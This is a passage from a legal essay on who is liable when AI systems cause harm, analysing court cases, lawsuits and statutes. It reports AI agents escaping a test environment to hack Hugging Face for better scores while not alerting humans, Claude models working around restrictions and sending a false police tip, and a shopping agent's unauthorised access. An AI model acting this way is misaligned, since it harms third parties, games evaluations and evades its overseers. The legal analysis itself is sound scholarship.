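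German courts treat ordinary search engines more leniently because the internet would be hard to use without them, and because their operators can't investigate every website. The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI summaries, because people can search without them and Google can compare a summary with the pages behind it. The judges also worried that victims would have no adequate remedy. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims those websites had never made, so if Google were liable only for obvious violations, it might be that no one was liable for the rest.

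The publishers asked for an injunction, which under German law doesn't require proof of fault, so the ruling doesn't make Google automatically liable for damages whenever a summary is wrong. The court prohibited Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It suggested that a duty to check an overview might arise only after a complaint, but it didn't have to decide this because the publishers had complained in February. Google had directed them to an online form and, three weeks later, asked for more information.

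The court gave little weight to Google's freedom-of-expression defence because the AI overview's opinions came from an algorithm and did not reflect anyone's convictions. Security Management reported that such statements have no free-speech protection, but the court accepted that Google could invoke freedom of expression and then decided that the publishers' interests outweighed it. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability unusual.

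The injunction is interim, and Google was preparing to appeal in mid-June 2026 (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is pursuing a similar lawsuit in Ontario over an AI summary that falsely called him a sex offender.

Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court, LG Berlin II (2026), reached the opposite result in a trade mark case. A perfume company objected that when users asked a search engine's AI features for cheaper imitations of its perfumes, the features named the brands and listed sellers of imitations. The court refused an injunction, holding that the operator had no determining influence on what the answers said, which depended on what other people had published. It also thought reasonable users would recognise the text as a summary of search results, not the operator's own content.

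Different legal tests explain part of the conflict. Trade mark law requires the operator to use the brand in its own commercial communication, and providing the technology for others to do so isn't enough. The facts also differ, because the Berlin summaries repeated comparisons from other websites, while the Munich summary contained claims found on none of them. But the courts also disagreed about control. The Munich judges asked who controls the system, while the Berlin judges asked who determines a particular answer. Developers control their systems far more than they control any single output, so the choice between these questions could decide many cases.

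Both German cases concern words, whereas a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity AI is closer to the break-in because it concerns what an agent did on another company's computers. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) reports that Perplexity's shopping agent logged into people's Amazon accounts at their request. In March 2026, a US federal court granted a preliminary injunction against the agent, finding that the users' permission was not enough because Amazon had not authorised the access. By June the case was before an appeals court. The purchasing agent in the break-in had no permission from anyone at the supplier, so the retailer could hardly use permission as a defence.

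### The programmer's knowledge

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whether trades between computers should stand when the price was absurd. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with its own software. After a fault in Quoine's platform, B2C2's software sold one cryptocurrency for another at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades without B2C2's consent, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

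Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, which lets courts set aside a contract if one party made a fundamental mistake about its terms and the other party knew. The traders on the other side believed that the platform had safeguards against such prices. But a program doesn't know what its trading partners believe, so the court had to identify a person whose knowledge counted.

The majority looked to the programmer's knowledge because the programmer sets the parameters that the algorithm follows, as RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the doctrine of unilateral mistake would apply if the programmer knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the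 program's offer, and had acted to take advantage of this. The trial court had considered only what the programmer thought when writing the software, but the Court of Appeal also considered the time from then until the contract was made. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that a user who learns of a mistake and leaves the program running to profit from it can therefore lose the trades too.

B2C2's programmer did not have the required knowledge, so Quoine lost. The majority also thought that the other traders had been mistaken about how the platform worked, not about a term of their contracts. One judge, Jonathan Mance, dissented and would have allowed a court to set aside a contract if a reasonable person would have seen the mistake as obvious. The decision is final because the Court of Appeal is Singapore's highest court.

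B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same outputs. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) describes the court's approach to knowledge in terms of deterministic algorithms. That approach is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model. The model's developer may know nothing about the market, and the retailer that uses the agent may never have considered what it will do with an odd price.

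If a court applied the majority's test to such an agent anyway, the agent's independence could help the company that uses it. When an agent decides more for itself, it is less likely that anyone foresaw a particular bargain, so it is harder to prove that someone meant to exploit a mistake. Mance's test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on what the programmer thought.

In the purchasing example, the supplier might argue that it accepted the orders only because it was mistaken about its own prices. Under the majority's test, the argument could fail if nobody at the retailer knew the agent had changed the prices. The argument would be much stronger if the manager had noticed the strange prices and let the agent continue. But the test applies only to whether the contracts stand, and the supplier could still sue over the break-in.

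### Work delegated to a vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software, which employers use to screen applicants. Every employer turned him down, often within minutes. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that Mobley sued Workday, but none of the employers, in February 2023. He claims that Workday's software discriminates by race, age and disability.

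US employment law mainly regulates employers, so Mobley had to argue that it applied to Workday, a software company. He first argued that Workday was an employment agency. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court rejected this because nothing showed that Workday recruited candidates. He also argued that the law covers "any agent" of an employer, and that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday.

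In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed this argument to proceed. Mobley alleged that Workday's software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, not just mechanically applying the employers' criteria. Lin saw nothing in the discrimination statutes that distinguished delegating a task to software from delegating it to a person. She dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but kept the disparate impact claims, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent.

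The "agent" in this theory is Workday, not its software. The software's role matters because it shows what kind of work the employers handed over to Workday. If the software had only stored applications or filtered them by a rule the employer chose, Workday would have looked more like a tool supplier. The software's independence from the employers therefore strengthens the case against Workday.

A legal agent must act under the principal's control, but the employers can't see Workday's decision rules or supervise the software as it works. Chang replies that the right to control is what matters, even if the employer rarely uses it. Employers can cancel the contract, switch features off, audit the results and overrule individual rejections. Agency law also recognises agents who exercise professional judgement that the principal has no right to direct.

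This reply may apply too broadly, since the customers of almost any software company can cancel their contract and switch features off. Chang also distinguishes vendors that take a substantive part in hiring from those that only supply a tool, such as a database company with no scoring feature. Most of the limit on the theory's scope would have to come from that distinction.

Treating Workday as an agent would add a defendant without excusing the employers, because the statute covers both employers and their agents.

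No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a defendant moving to dismiss argues that there is no legal claim even if everything in the complaint is true. In May 2025, Judge Lin gave preliminary approval for people across the country to join the age-discrimination claim. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period.

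Workday then argued that the age-discrimination law does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. It said that an earlier ruling to the contrary had relied on a government agency's reading of the law, and that a 2024 Supreme Court decision had barred courts from deferring to such readings. Lin disagreed that the earlier ruling depended on deference, and in March 2026 Workday asked for permission to appeal before trial. Fellows (2026) reports that by early July Lin had also largely denied another motion to dismiss. According to ASE, the claims that went ahead include one that the software disadvantages disabled people through indirect signs such as gaps in employment.

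### A defective product and a distracted driver

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour, where the limit was 45, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and severely injured Dillon Angulo.

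Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that requires constant attention, and Tesla's instructions told drivers to use it only on divided highways without stop signs or crossing traffic. McGee was also pressing the accelerator. Tesla said that a distracted driver had caused the crash and that Autopilot had nothing to do with it, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla's defence relied on how little its system could do without a human, which is the reverse of the argument in *Moffatt*.

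Judge Beth Bloom ruled in June 2025 that a jury should hear the case. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes two possible design flaws: drivers could switch Autopilot on where it wasn't meant to work, and it did too little to make them pay attention. Autopilot switched off when a driver ignored repeated warnings, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive. It had switched off this way 23 times in the three months McGee owned the car, including once during the fatal drive. An expert for the plaintiffs thought a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

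The plaintiffs also had evidence of Tesla's public statements. A 2016 advertisement said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had spoken of its cars' "superhuman sensors". Bloom dismissed a separate claim of negligent misrepresentation but allowed the plaintiffs to seek punitive damages, which made it likely that the jury would hear such statements. She also wrote that McGee's carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025).

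In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Under comparative fault, jurors first decide the amount of the victims' losses and then divide responsibility for them by percentage. Hanson Bridgett (2025), a law firm, puts the award to Benavides Leon's parents at $59 million before it was reduced to Tesla's share. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts Tesla owes. Angulo's full award and the totals are calculated from these figures.

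| | Full loss | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Angulo | about $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total compensation | about $129 million | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |

The remaining $86 million, roughly, is McGee's share, and Tesla doesn't owe it. The victims had sued McGee separately and settled for an undisclosed sum. Some legal systems instead apply joint and several liability, which lets victims collect the full amount from any party at fault. Under that rule, Tesla might have had to pay the whole $129 million and try to recover part of it from McGee. The difference matters most when one party is an individual who could never pay that much.

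McGee's and Tesla's shares of the fault add up to 100%, so the jury assigned none to Autopilot. People in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment often assigned some of the fault to an AI system and had to redistribute it when they learned that the law doesn't allow this. In the Tesla case, the jury could consider any contribution by Autopilot only as part of Tesla's or McGee's conduct.

Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the approximately $243 million Tesla has to pay. They punish a defendant's conduct, and the court did not reduce them to 33%, so the percentages did not determine most of the total.

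Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July, business groups supporting Tesla filed the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They argue that McGee overrode the car's safety features and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. They also say ordinary buyers would not have expected the technologies the car lacked, such as limits on where Autopilot works and a camera to monitor the driver. They warn that manufacturers will stop offering new safety features if offering one creates a duty to add more.

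The point about other cars has some merit, because Florida law judges a design by the technology available when the manufacturer made it. It is less convincing against the longer lockout, since Autopilot could already detect inattention and switch itself off. The repeated lockouts also make it difficult to argue that Tesla could not have foreseen a driver like McGee. Whether a longer lockout would have prevented this crash is a separate question, and Tesla attacked the claim that it would have as speculative.

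Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, also asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. A limit based on Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

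In an earlier Autopilot trial, in 2023, a California jury found that Tesla was not responsible for a fatal crash in which, the plaintiffs claimed, Autopilot had steered the car off the road. Fasken's *California jury finds that Tesla’s Autopilot feature not responsible for fatal accident* (2023) reports that Tesla presented evidence that the driver had drunk alcohol, and argued that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on. The jury had to decide whether the car had a manufacturing defect, meaning an error in how it was made, whereas the Florida plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was dangerous even when it worked as designed.

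### Whether independence changed any outcome

None of these courts excused a company because its AI had made its own decision. The Berlin ruling comes closest, but it attributed the AI's answers to what other people had published, not to a choice by the AI. The facts that counted against companies mostly concerned what they had offered the public and what they could have checked or prevented. For example, an airline had put a chatbot on its website to answer customers, and Tesla's system had repeatedly recorded McGee's inattention.

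These cases are a limited test of the autonomy argument, because hardly anyone made it properly. The systems in them were also doing roughly the jobs that companies had given them, such as answering questions or screening applicants, whereas the purchasing agent went beyond its job when it broke into the supplier's computers. A court that treats everything a system does as the company's own act would still hold the retailer liable, but none of these cases required a court to adopt that rule.

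Schneier (2026) argues in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat a company's AI agents like its human ones. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for their errors, so excusing an AI's errors would reward the company for replacing its staff. However, employers are usually liable only for wrongs that are closely enough connected with an employee's work. If courts applied this limit to AI agents, the supplier's claim would be stronger if the manager had asked for lower costs than if the manager had only asked for goods at the listed price. The retailer could then benefit from showing that its agent had chosen the goal itself, unless the supplier could prove that the retailer had been careless in giving the agent so much freedom.

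## Intent, and the defence that the AI acted on its own

Air Canada, Google and Tesla lost their cases without anyone having to prove that they meant to do harm. But many other legal wrongs require a particular state of mind. Theft requires an intention to take someone else's property, and fraud requires a deception that is at least reckless. When an AI agent chooses an unlawful way to do a lawful task, there may be no human with the required state of mind.

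### The missing state of mind

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its central offences apply to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. One of them requires only recklessness about the resulting damage, but the access must still be intentional. Victims who sue under the Act must also prove a violation, so the intent requirement applies to civil suits as well as prosecutions.

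Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, 2026). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws in some cases, because legislators wrote that standard for human offenders (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*, 2026). But he thought that victims could still rely on ordinary tort law, and that the Federal Trade Commission could act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

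Ohm's alternatives may not help everyone. A negligence claim doesn't require intent, but American courts often refuse damages for negligence if the loss is purely financial. The supplier in the purchasing example lost only money, so it may need a claim that depends on someone's state of mind.

American criminal law commonly distinguishes four states of mind, which come from the Model Penal Code, an influential draft law. The examples show how each might apply to the purchasing manager.

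| State of mind | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Wanting the result | The manager orders the break-in |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of it | The manager knows that the agent breaks in whenever it has to cut costs |
| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a serious risk | The manager has read that the agent sometimes breaks in, and uses it anyway |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk that one should have noticed | The manager never read the developer's warning |

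If the manager orders the break-in, the manager is guilty whatever the agent's abilities, just as an adult who sends a small child to steal is guilty of the theft. If the manager asks only for lower costs and the agent chooses the break-in, the manager may have intended nothing unlawful. If the agent also came up with the goal of saving money, the manager didn't even intend the savings. The agent's independence is more useful as an excuse in criminal cases than in the civil cases, because a prosecutor has less human intention to point to.

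Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, American courts treat people as knowing something if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. This could apply to a manager who keeps instructions vague for the same reason that some people in Köbis and colleagues' experiments turned the dial towards profit. But the prosecutor would need evidence that the manager suspected a break-in, and the agent's logs are unlikely to contain it.

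### Judging AI by objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI programs don't have intentions in the way humans do, so a rule that depends on intention might protect anyone who uses AI from liability. They propose treating the programs as risky agents that act on behalf of people, and holding those people responsible for the risks. In their view, replacing a human agent with an AI should not lower anyone's duty of care.

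They adapt two methods that the law already uses when it can't tell what someone was thinking, or when the defendant is a company and has no single mind:

- Ascribed intention: the law treats someone as having intended a result, whatever they actually thought. Ayres and Balkin would presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions.
- Objective standards: the law compares someone's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Where a human would be liable only for purpose, knowledge or recklessness, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably.

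Defamation is one of Ayres and Balkin's two examples. In the US, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to list a person's crimes and it makes some up. Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask what the chatbot knew. They compare the chatbot to a defective product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care in choosing the training data, filtering the output and testing for this kind of error. A user who publishes the list does have intentions, so the ordinary rules would mostly apply to them.

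The other example is copyright. A court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. In their view, a language model can't infringe wilfully, so they would look at whether the people who designed and used it acted reasonably.

Ayres and Balkin argue that the law loses little by dropping the mental-state requirement for AI, because the requirement exists mainly to protect human liberty. If people could be punished for innocent mistakes in what they say, for instance, some would keep quiet about things worth saying. A program has no liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit doesn't stop it from speaking.

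However, people would pay the damages or go to prison. A small business might avoid a useful agent if an honest misjudgement about the agent's safety could lead to punishment. This worry is fairly weak if the business only has to compensate the victim, and much stronger if its owner could go to prison. Ayres and Balkin include criminal law among the areas where intention causes difficulty, but both of their examples are civil.

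Their two methods can also give different results. Suppose the retailer restricted its purchasing agent as carefully as any company could, and the agent still broke into the supplier's system. The supplier's loss was a foreseeable consequence of lowering its prices, so the law would presume that the agent intended it. The retailer would be liable if a court then attributed that intention to it, as the court might with an employee's, but not if the court asked only whether the retailer acted reasonably.

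Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose that courts use a set of factors to decide when an AI's conduct counts as intentional for a particular legal rule. They cite experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies, but they don't want to make AI systems legal persons. A test of functional intent like Chiappetta and Mahari's could be useful evidence under this approach. It would matter much less to Ayres and Balkin, who would examine what the people involved did. A court that found an agent had intended a break-in would still have to decide which person or company should answer for that intention, which Gervais and Nay treat as a separate question.

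### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing left the test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for data that would improve their scores, according to a complaint described in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The break-in therefore resembles the version of the purchasing example in which a human sets the goal and the agent chooses an unlawful way to reach it.

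OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user, so it can't easily blame another company in the chain. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack over about two and a half days, as Stanciuc recounts in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

OpenAI and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each published a report on the incident in August. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports some of the findings that later appeared in court papers. Some agents' written reasoning showed that they knew their conduct was "out of scope and unethical", and the agents didn't try to alert any humans. A prosecutor could use such reasoning from a human hacker as evidence of a guilty mind, but it's much less clear what the agents' reasoning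 proves about anyone at OpenAI.

### LASST's lawsuit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. The suit relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer or causes someone else to access it. The law can therefore apply even if no OpenAI employee carried out the break-in personally.

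LASST still has to show knowledge. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges both that the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems without permission and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness".

The first allegation helps LASST only if a court accepts that software can know something in the sense of a criminal statute, and that its knowledge counts as the company's. The second depends on evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew. If OpenAI learned of the attack days later, its staff didn't know about this particular break-in while it was happening. LASST would then have to prove wilful blindness, or persuade the court that it was enough for OpenAI to know that its agents were likely to break into somebody's computers.

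Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises LASST's case as a claim that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control. LASST says OpenAI took a compromised part of its test system offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and that the agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. If this is right, somebody at OpenAI had a warning before the attack. The strength of the warning depends on what the staff had found by then and what they changed before they resumed testing.

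LASST also points out that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking. This is weaker evidence by itself, because the filters could prevent a tester from measuring how well a model can hack. But removing the filters made it more important to contain and monitor the agents. LASST lists other incidents, including an attack in May on RubyGems, a software repository. That attack became public only after July, so it supports LASST's argument about knowledge only if OpenAI knew of it before the public did.

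The court might never reach these questions, because LASST wasn't the victim of the break-in. It sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which requires it to show an injury of its own. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and others about the incident instead of doing other work. In 2023, the California Supreme Court allowed a doctors' association to sue on a similar basis, so the argument has some chance. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, said the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, was not taking action.

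LASST wants a court order rather than damages. The order would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, including through its agents. Because of the word "knowingly", OpenAI could argue that it hadn't violated the order if agents broke out again and nobody at the company knew.

### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's reply

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the same court on 16 November 2026. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance by developing advanced models without necessary safeguards, and of misleading the public about safety. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) quotes his claims that OpenAI "knowingly tested a dangerous product" and that the attack was the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety.

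These claims concern decisions that people at OpenAI made. California doesn't need to prove that anyone intended the break-in or that the agents had intentions. It alleges that OpenAI knew it was testing dangerous models without proper safeguards, which is easier to prove than knowledge of a particular intrusion.

According to the state's complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. How much OpenAI could have foreseen in July depends on how many of those incidents it had discovered by then. California says that some of the incidents happened before the Hugging Face attack. It also accuses OpenAI of answering a subpoena in September mostly with public information and redacted documents.

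| | LASST | California |
|---|---|---|
| Main claims | Unfair competition, based partly on the computer crime law | Public nuisance, and unfair competition by misleading the public |
| What OpenAI allegedly knew | That its agents were accessing other people's computers, or it was wilfully blind to this | That it was testing dangerous models without proper safeguards |
| What the plaintiff wants | Court orders and legal fees | Court orders, surrender of profits, and $2,500 per violation |

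Both cases are at the complaint stage, so what the plaintiffs say about OpenAI's knowledge is still only an allegation.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a serious incident but said LASST's suit was "completely without merit". Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded to California's suit by saying that the state appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to steps OpenAI had taken since the attack, such as publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

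Pusateri's reply may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors. But if the whole industry had identified the problem before July, OpenAI will find it harder to say that nobody could have expected the attack. In these public statements, OpenAI doesn't argue that it escapes liability because its agents acted by themselves, and a California statute would bar that argument in court.

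### What section 1714.46 bars

The statute is the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, also known by its bill number, AB 316. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and has three parts:

- Subsection (a) defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, so a court doesn't have to decide whether the system is an agent.
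- Subsection (b) applies to defendants who developed, modified or used the AI. They may not assert as a defence "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".
- Subsection (c) protects other arguments. Defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability. They can also present other evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

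Legislators adopted the ban as a precaution. In its analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee found no examples of a defendant using the defence successfully. It cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as a failed attempt.

The version the committee examined in June 2025 contained only the ban. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that courts would read the ban as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. They said such evidence could be relevant to causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Subsection (c) of the final law covers the same three subjects.

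If the supplier sued the retailer in California, the statute would probably affect the retailer's arguments as follows:

| The retailer's argument | Allowed? |
|---|---|
| "The agent did it by itself, so we aren't liable" | No |
| "Somebody else changed the prices" | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| "No careful company would have expected a purchasing agent to hack a supplier" | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
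| "The developer knew about this behaviour and didn't warn us" | Yes, as evidence about the developer's fault |
| "Nobody here knew about the break-in" | Yes, if the supplier's claim requires knowledge |

The foreseeability argument could bring back much of the banned defence. A retailer that may not argue "the agent acted autonomously" can still argue "the agent acted in a way nobody could have expected", and use the same logs as evidence. But the second argument makes the retailer's own conduct relevant. It would fail if the retailer knew its agent sometimes ignored restrictions, however independently the agent behaved.

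Courts also usually ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. As companies disclose more incidents, defendants will find it harder to argue that unauthorised access by an AI agent was unforeseeable. That argument might have worked in 2024, but it would be much weaker after the Hugging Face attack.

The ban could matter more in disputes about causation. If a company carelessly leaves a door unlocked and a thief walks in, a court may decide that the thief's free choice breaks the chain of causation between the company and the loss. A developer could try to argue that its AI agent's choice breaks the chain in the same way. Subsection (b) seems to rule this out, because it bars the agent's autonomy as a defence. But subsection (c) allows evidence relevant to causation, so courts will have to decide how much a defendant can say about what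 the agent chose.

The statute also leaves the plaintiff's burden of proof unchanged. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that it would not make a case any easier to prove. This is a problem for LASST, which argues that OpenAI developed and deployed the agents "and it is thus responsible". Section 1714.46 removes one of OpenAI's possible defences, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI had the knowledge the computer crime law requires.

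### The AI Agent Accountability Act

In the autumn of 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would change the mental requirements for liability. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. An "operator" roughly corresponds to the deployer or user in the purchasing example.

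The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and set a separate test for each party. A Taiwanese news report, 葉's *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (2026), describes the tests as follows:

- An operator is liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- A developer is liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place, and knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking.

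Federal and state attorneys general could bring cases against operators and developers, including for conspiracy and attempts. Murphy said executives could go to prison.

Hawley's own description of the bill differs in ways that could change the outcome of a case. When he announced it, he said it would make users liable for reckless deployment and AI firms liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call. A purchasing manager who merely suspected that an agent might break in could escape liability if operators have to know what their agents will do, but could be liable for ignoring that suspicion if reckless deployment is enough.

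The difference is just as large for developers. A reckless developer knows of a serious risk and ignores it, whereas the "should have known" test also covers a developer that never noticed the risk. That test is close to negligence and to the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin recommend. Prosecutors using it would no longer need to find someone at the company who intended a break-in.

For the most capable models, whether the developer knew about the hacking skills may hardly matter, since developers test for them. OpenAI was measuring those skills when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A case would then depend mainly on whether the safeguards were reasonable. The purchasing agent's developer might be liable if its own tests had shown break-ins and it had done little about them, even if the retailer didn't know of the danger.

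Developers usually know more than operators about what a model can do, which is a reason to expect more of them. But American courts seldom imprison people for carelessness alone, and experts may disagree about which safeguards are reasonable for a new technology. A negligence test is therefore easier to justify for damages than for criminal punishment. The bill couldn't make the July attack a crime, because the US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

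The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is to make creators "liable for what they build and generate". Weil's warning directly challenges this policy, since the threat of liability can't influence a company that no existing law makes liable. Ohm would go further than Hawley and Murphy and adopt strict liability for developers.

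### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

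In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the tip was marked as spam and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force responded the same day. According to Stanciuc, it told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm, and said it would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". A company can fail to report an incident or repair the harm whether or not anyone intended the incident. In Anthropic's case, the delay also resulted from human conduct, though no employee is known to have wanted the tip itself.

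Laws against false reports generally apply to people who know their report is untrue. If nobody at Anthropic knew about the tip when Claude sent it, this may be the kind of case Weil describes, in which an act could be a crime if a human did it, but no human had the necessary state of mind. The Hawley–Murphy bill would probably not change that, because it deals with hacking, and sending a tip through a public form does not require hacking.

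## Rules that assign liability by role and degree of control

When a machine causes harm, a court may find that no person was guilty or careless. A legislature can avoid this problem by deciding in advance who is liable. Lawmakers have gone furthest with cars, because engineers already grade driving systems by how much of the driving they do.

### Who is driving?

SAE International, an engineering organisation, publishes the best-known scale.

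| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | Does the rest |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | Watches the road constantly |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | Takes over when asked |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions, and can stop safely by itself | Need not take over |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a human could | Nothing |

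The important step for liability is from level 2 to level 3, because at level 3 the human no longer has to watch the road. Tesla's Autopilot was a level 2 system, which helped Tesla blame the driver for the Florida crash.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tests whether a vehicle can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene, rather than using its SAE level. The government can authorise a vehicle that passes as self-driving in specified places and conditions. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives and must have the money to meet its obligations. Some vehicles also need a "user-in-charge", a person on board who could take the controls but isn't using them. For vehicles without one, such as driverless taxis, a licensed operator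 oversees each journey.

While the system is driving, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives. If the vehicle runs a red light, the person in the driver's seat has committed no offence. They must still be fit to drive and have insurance, and they lose the immunity if the vehicle signals them to take over and they don't do so within a set period.

If a self-driving vehicle runs a red light, the Act lets regulators fine the company responsible for it, order the company to fix the problem, or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation, but the company isn't guilty of the driving offence in the driver's place. The company does commit a crime if it gives regulators false safety information or withholds information it should have disclosed, and the penalty is heavier if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Parliament has therefore accepted that sometimes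 no one can be convicted for bad driving, and relies on regulation to make the company improve. *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, a 2025 policy brief from the European think tank Interface, overstates the Act's effect when it says that the manufacturer or software developer is directly liable for driving offences.

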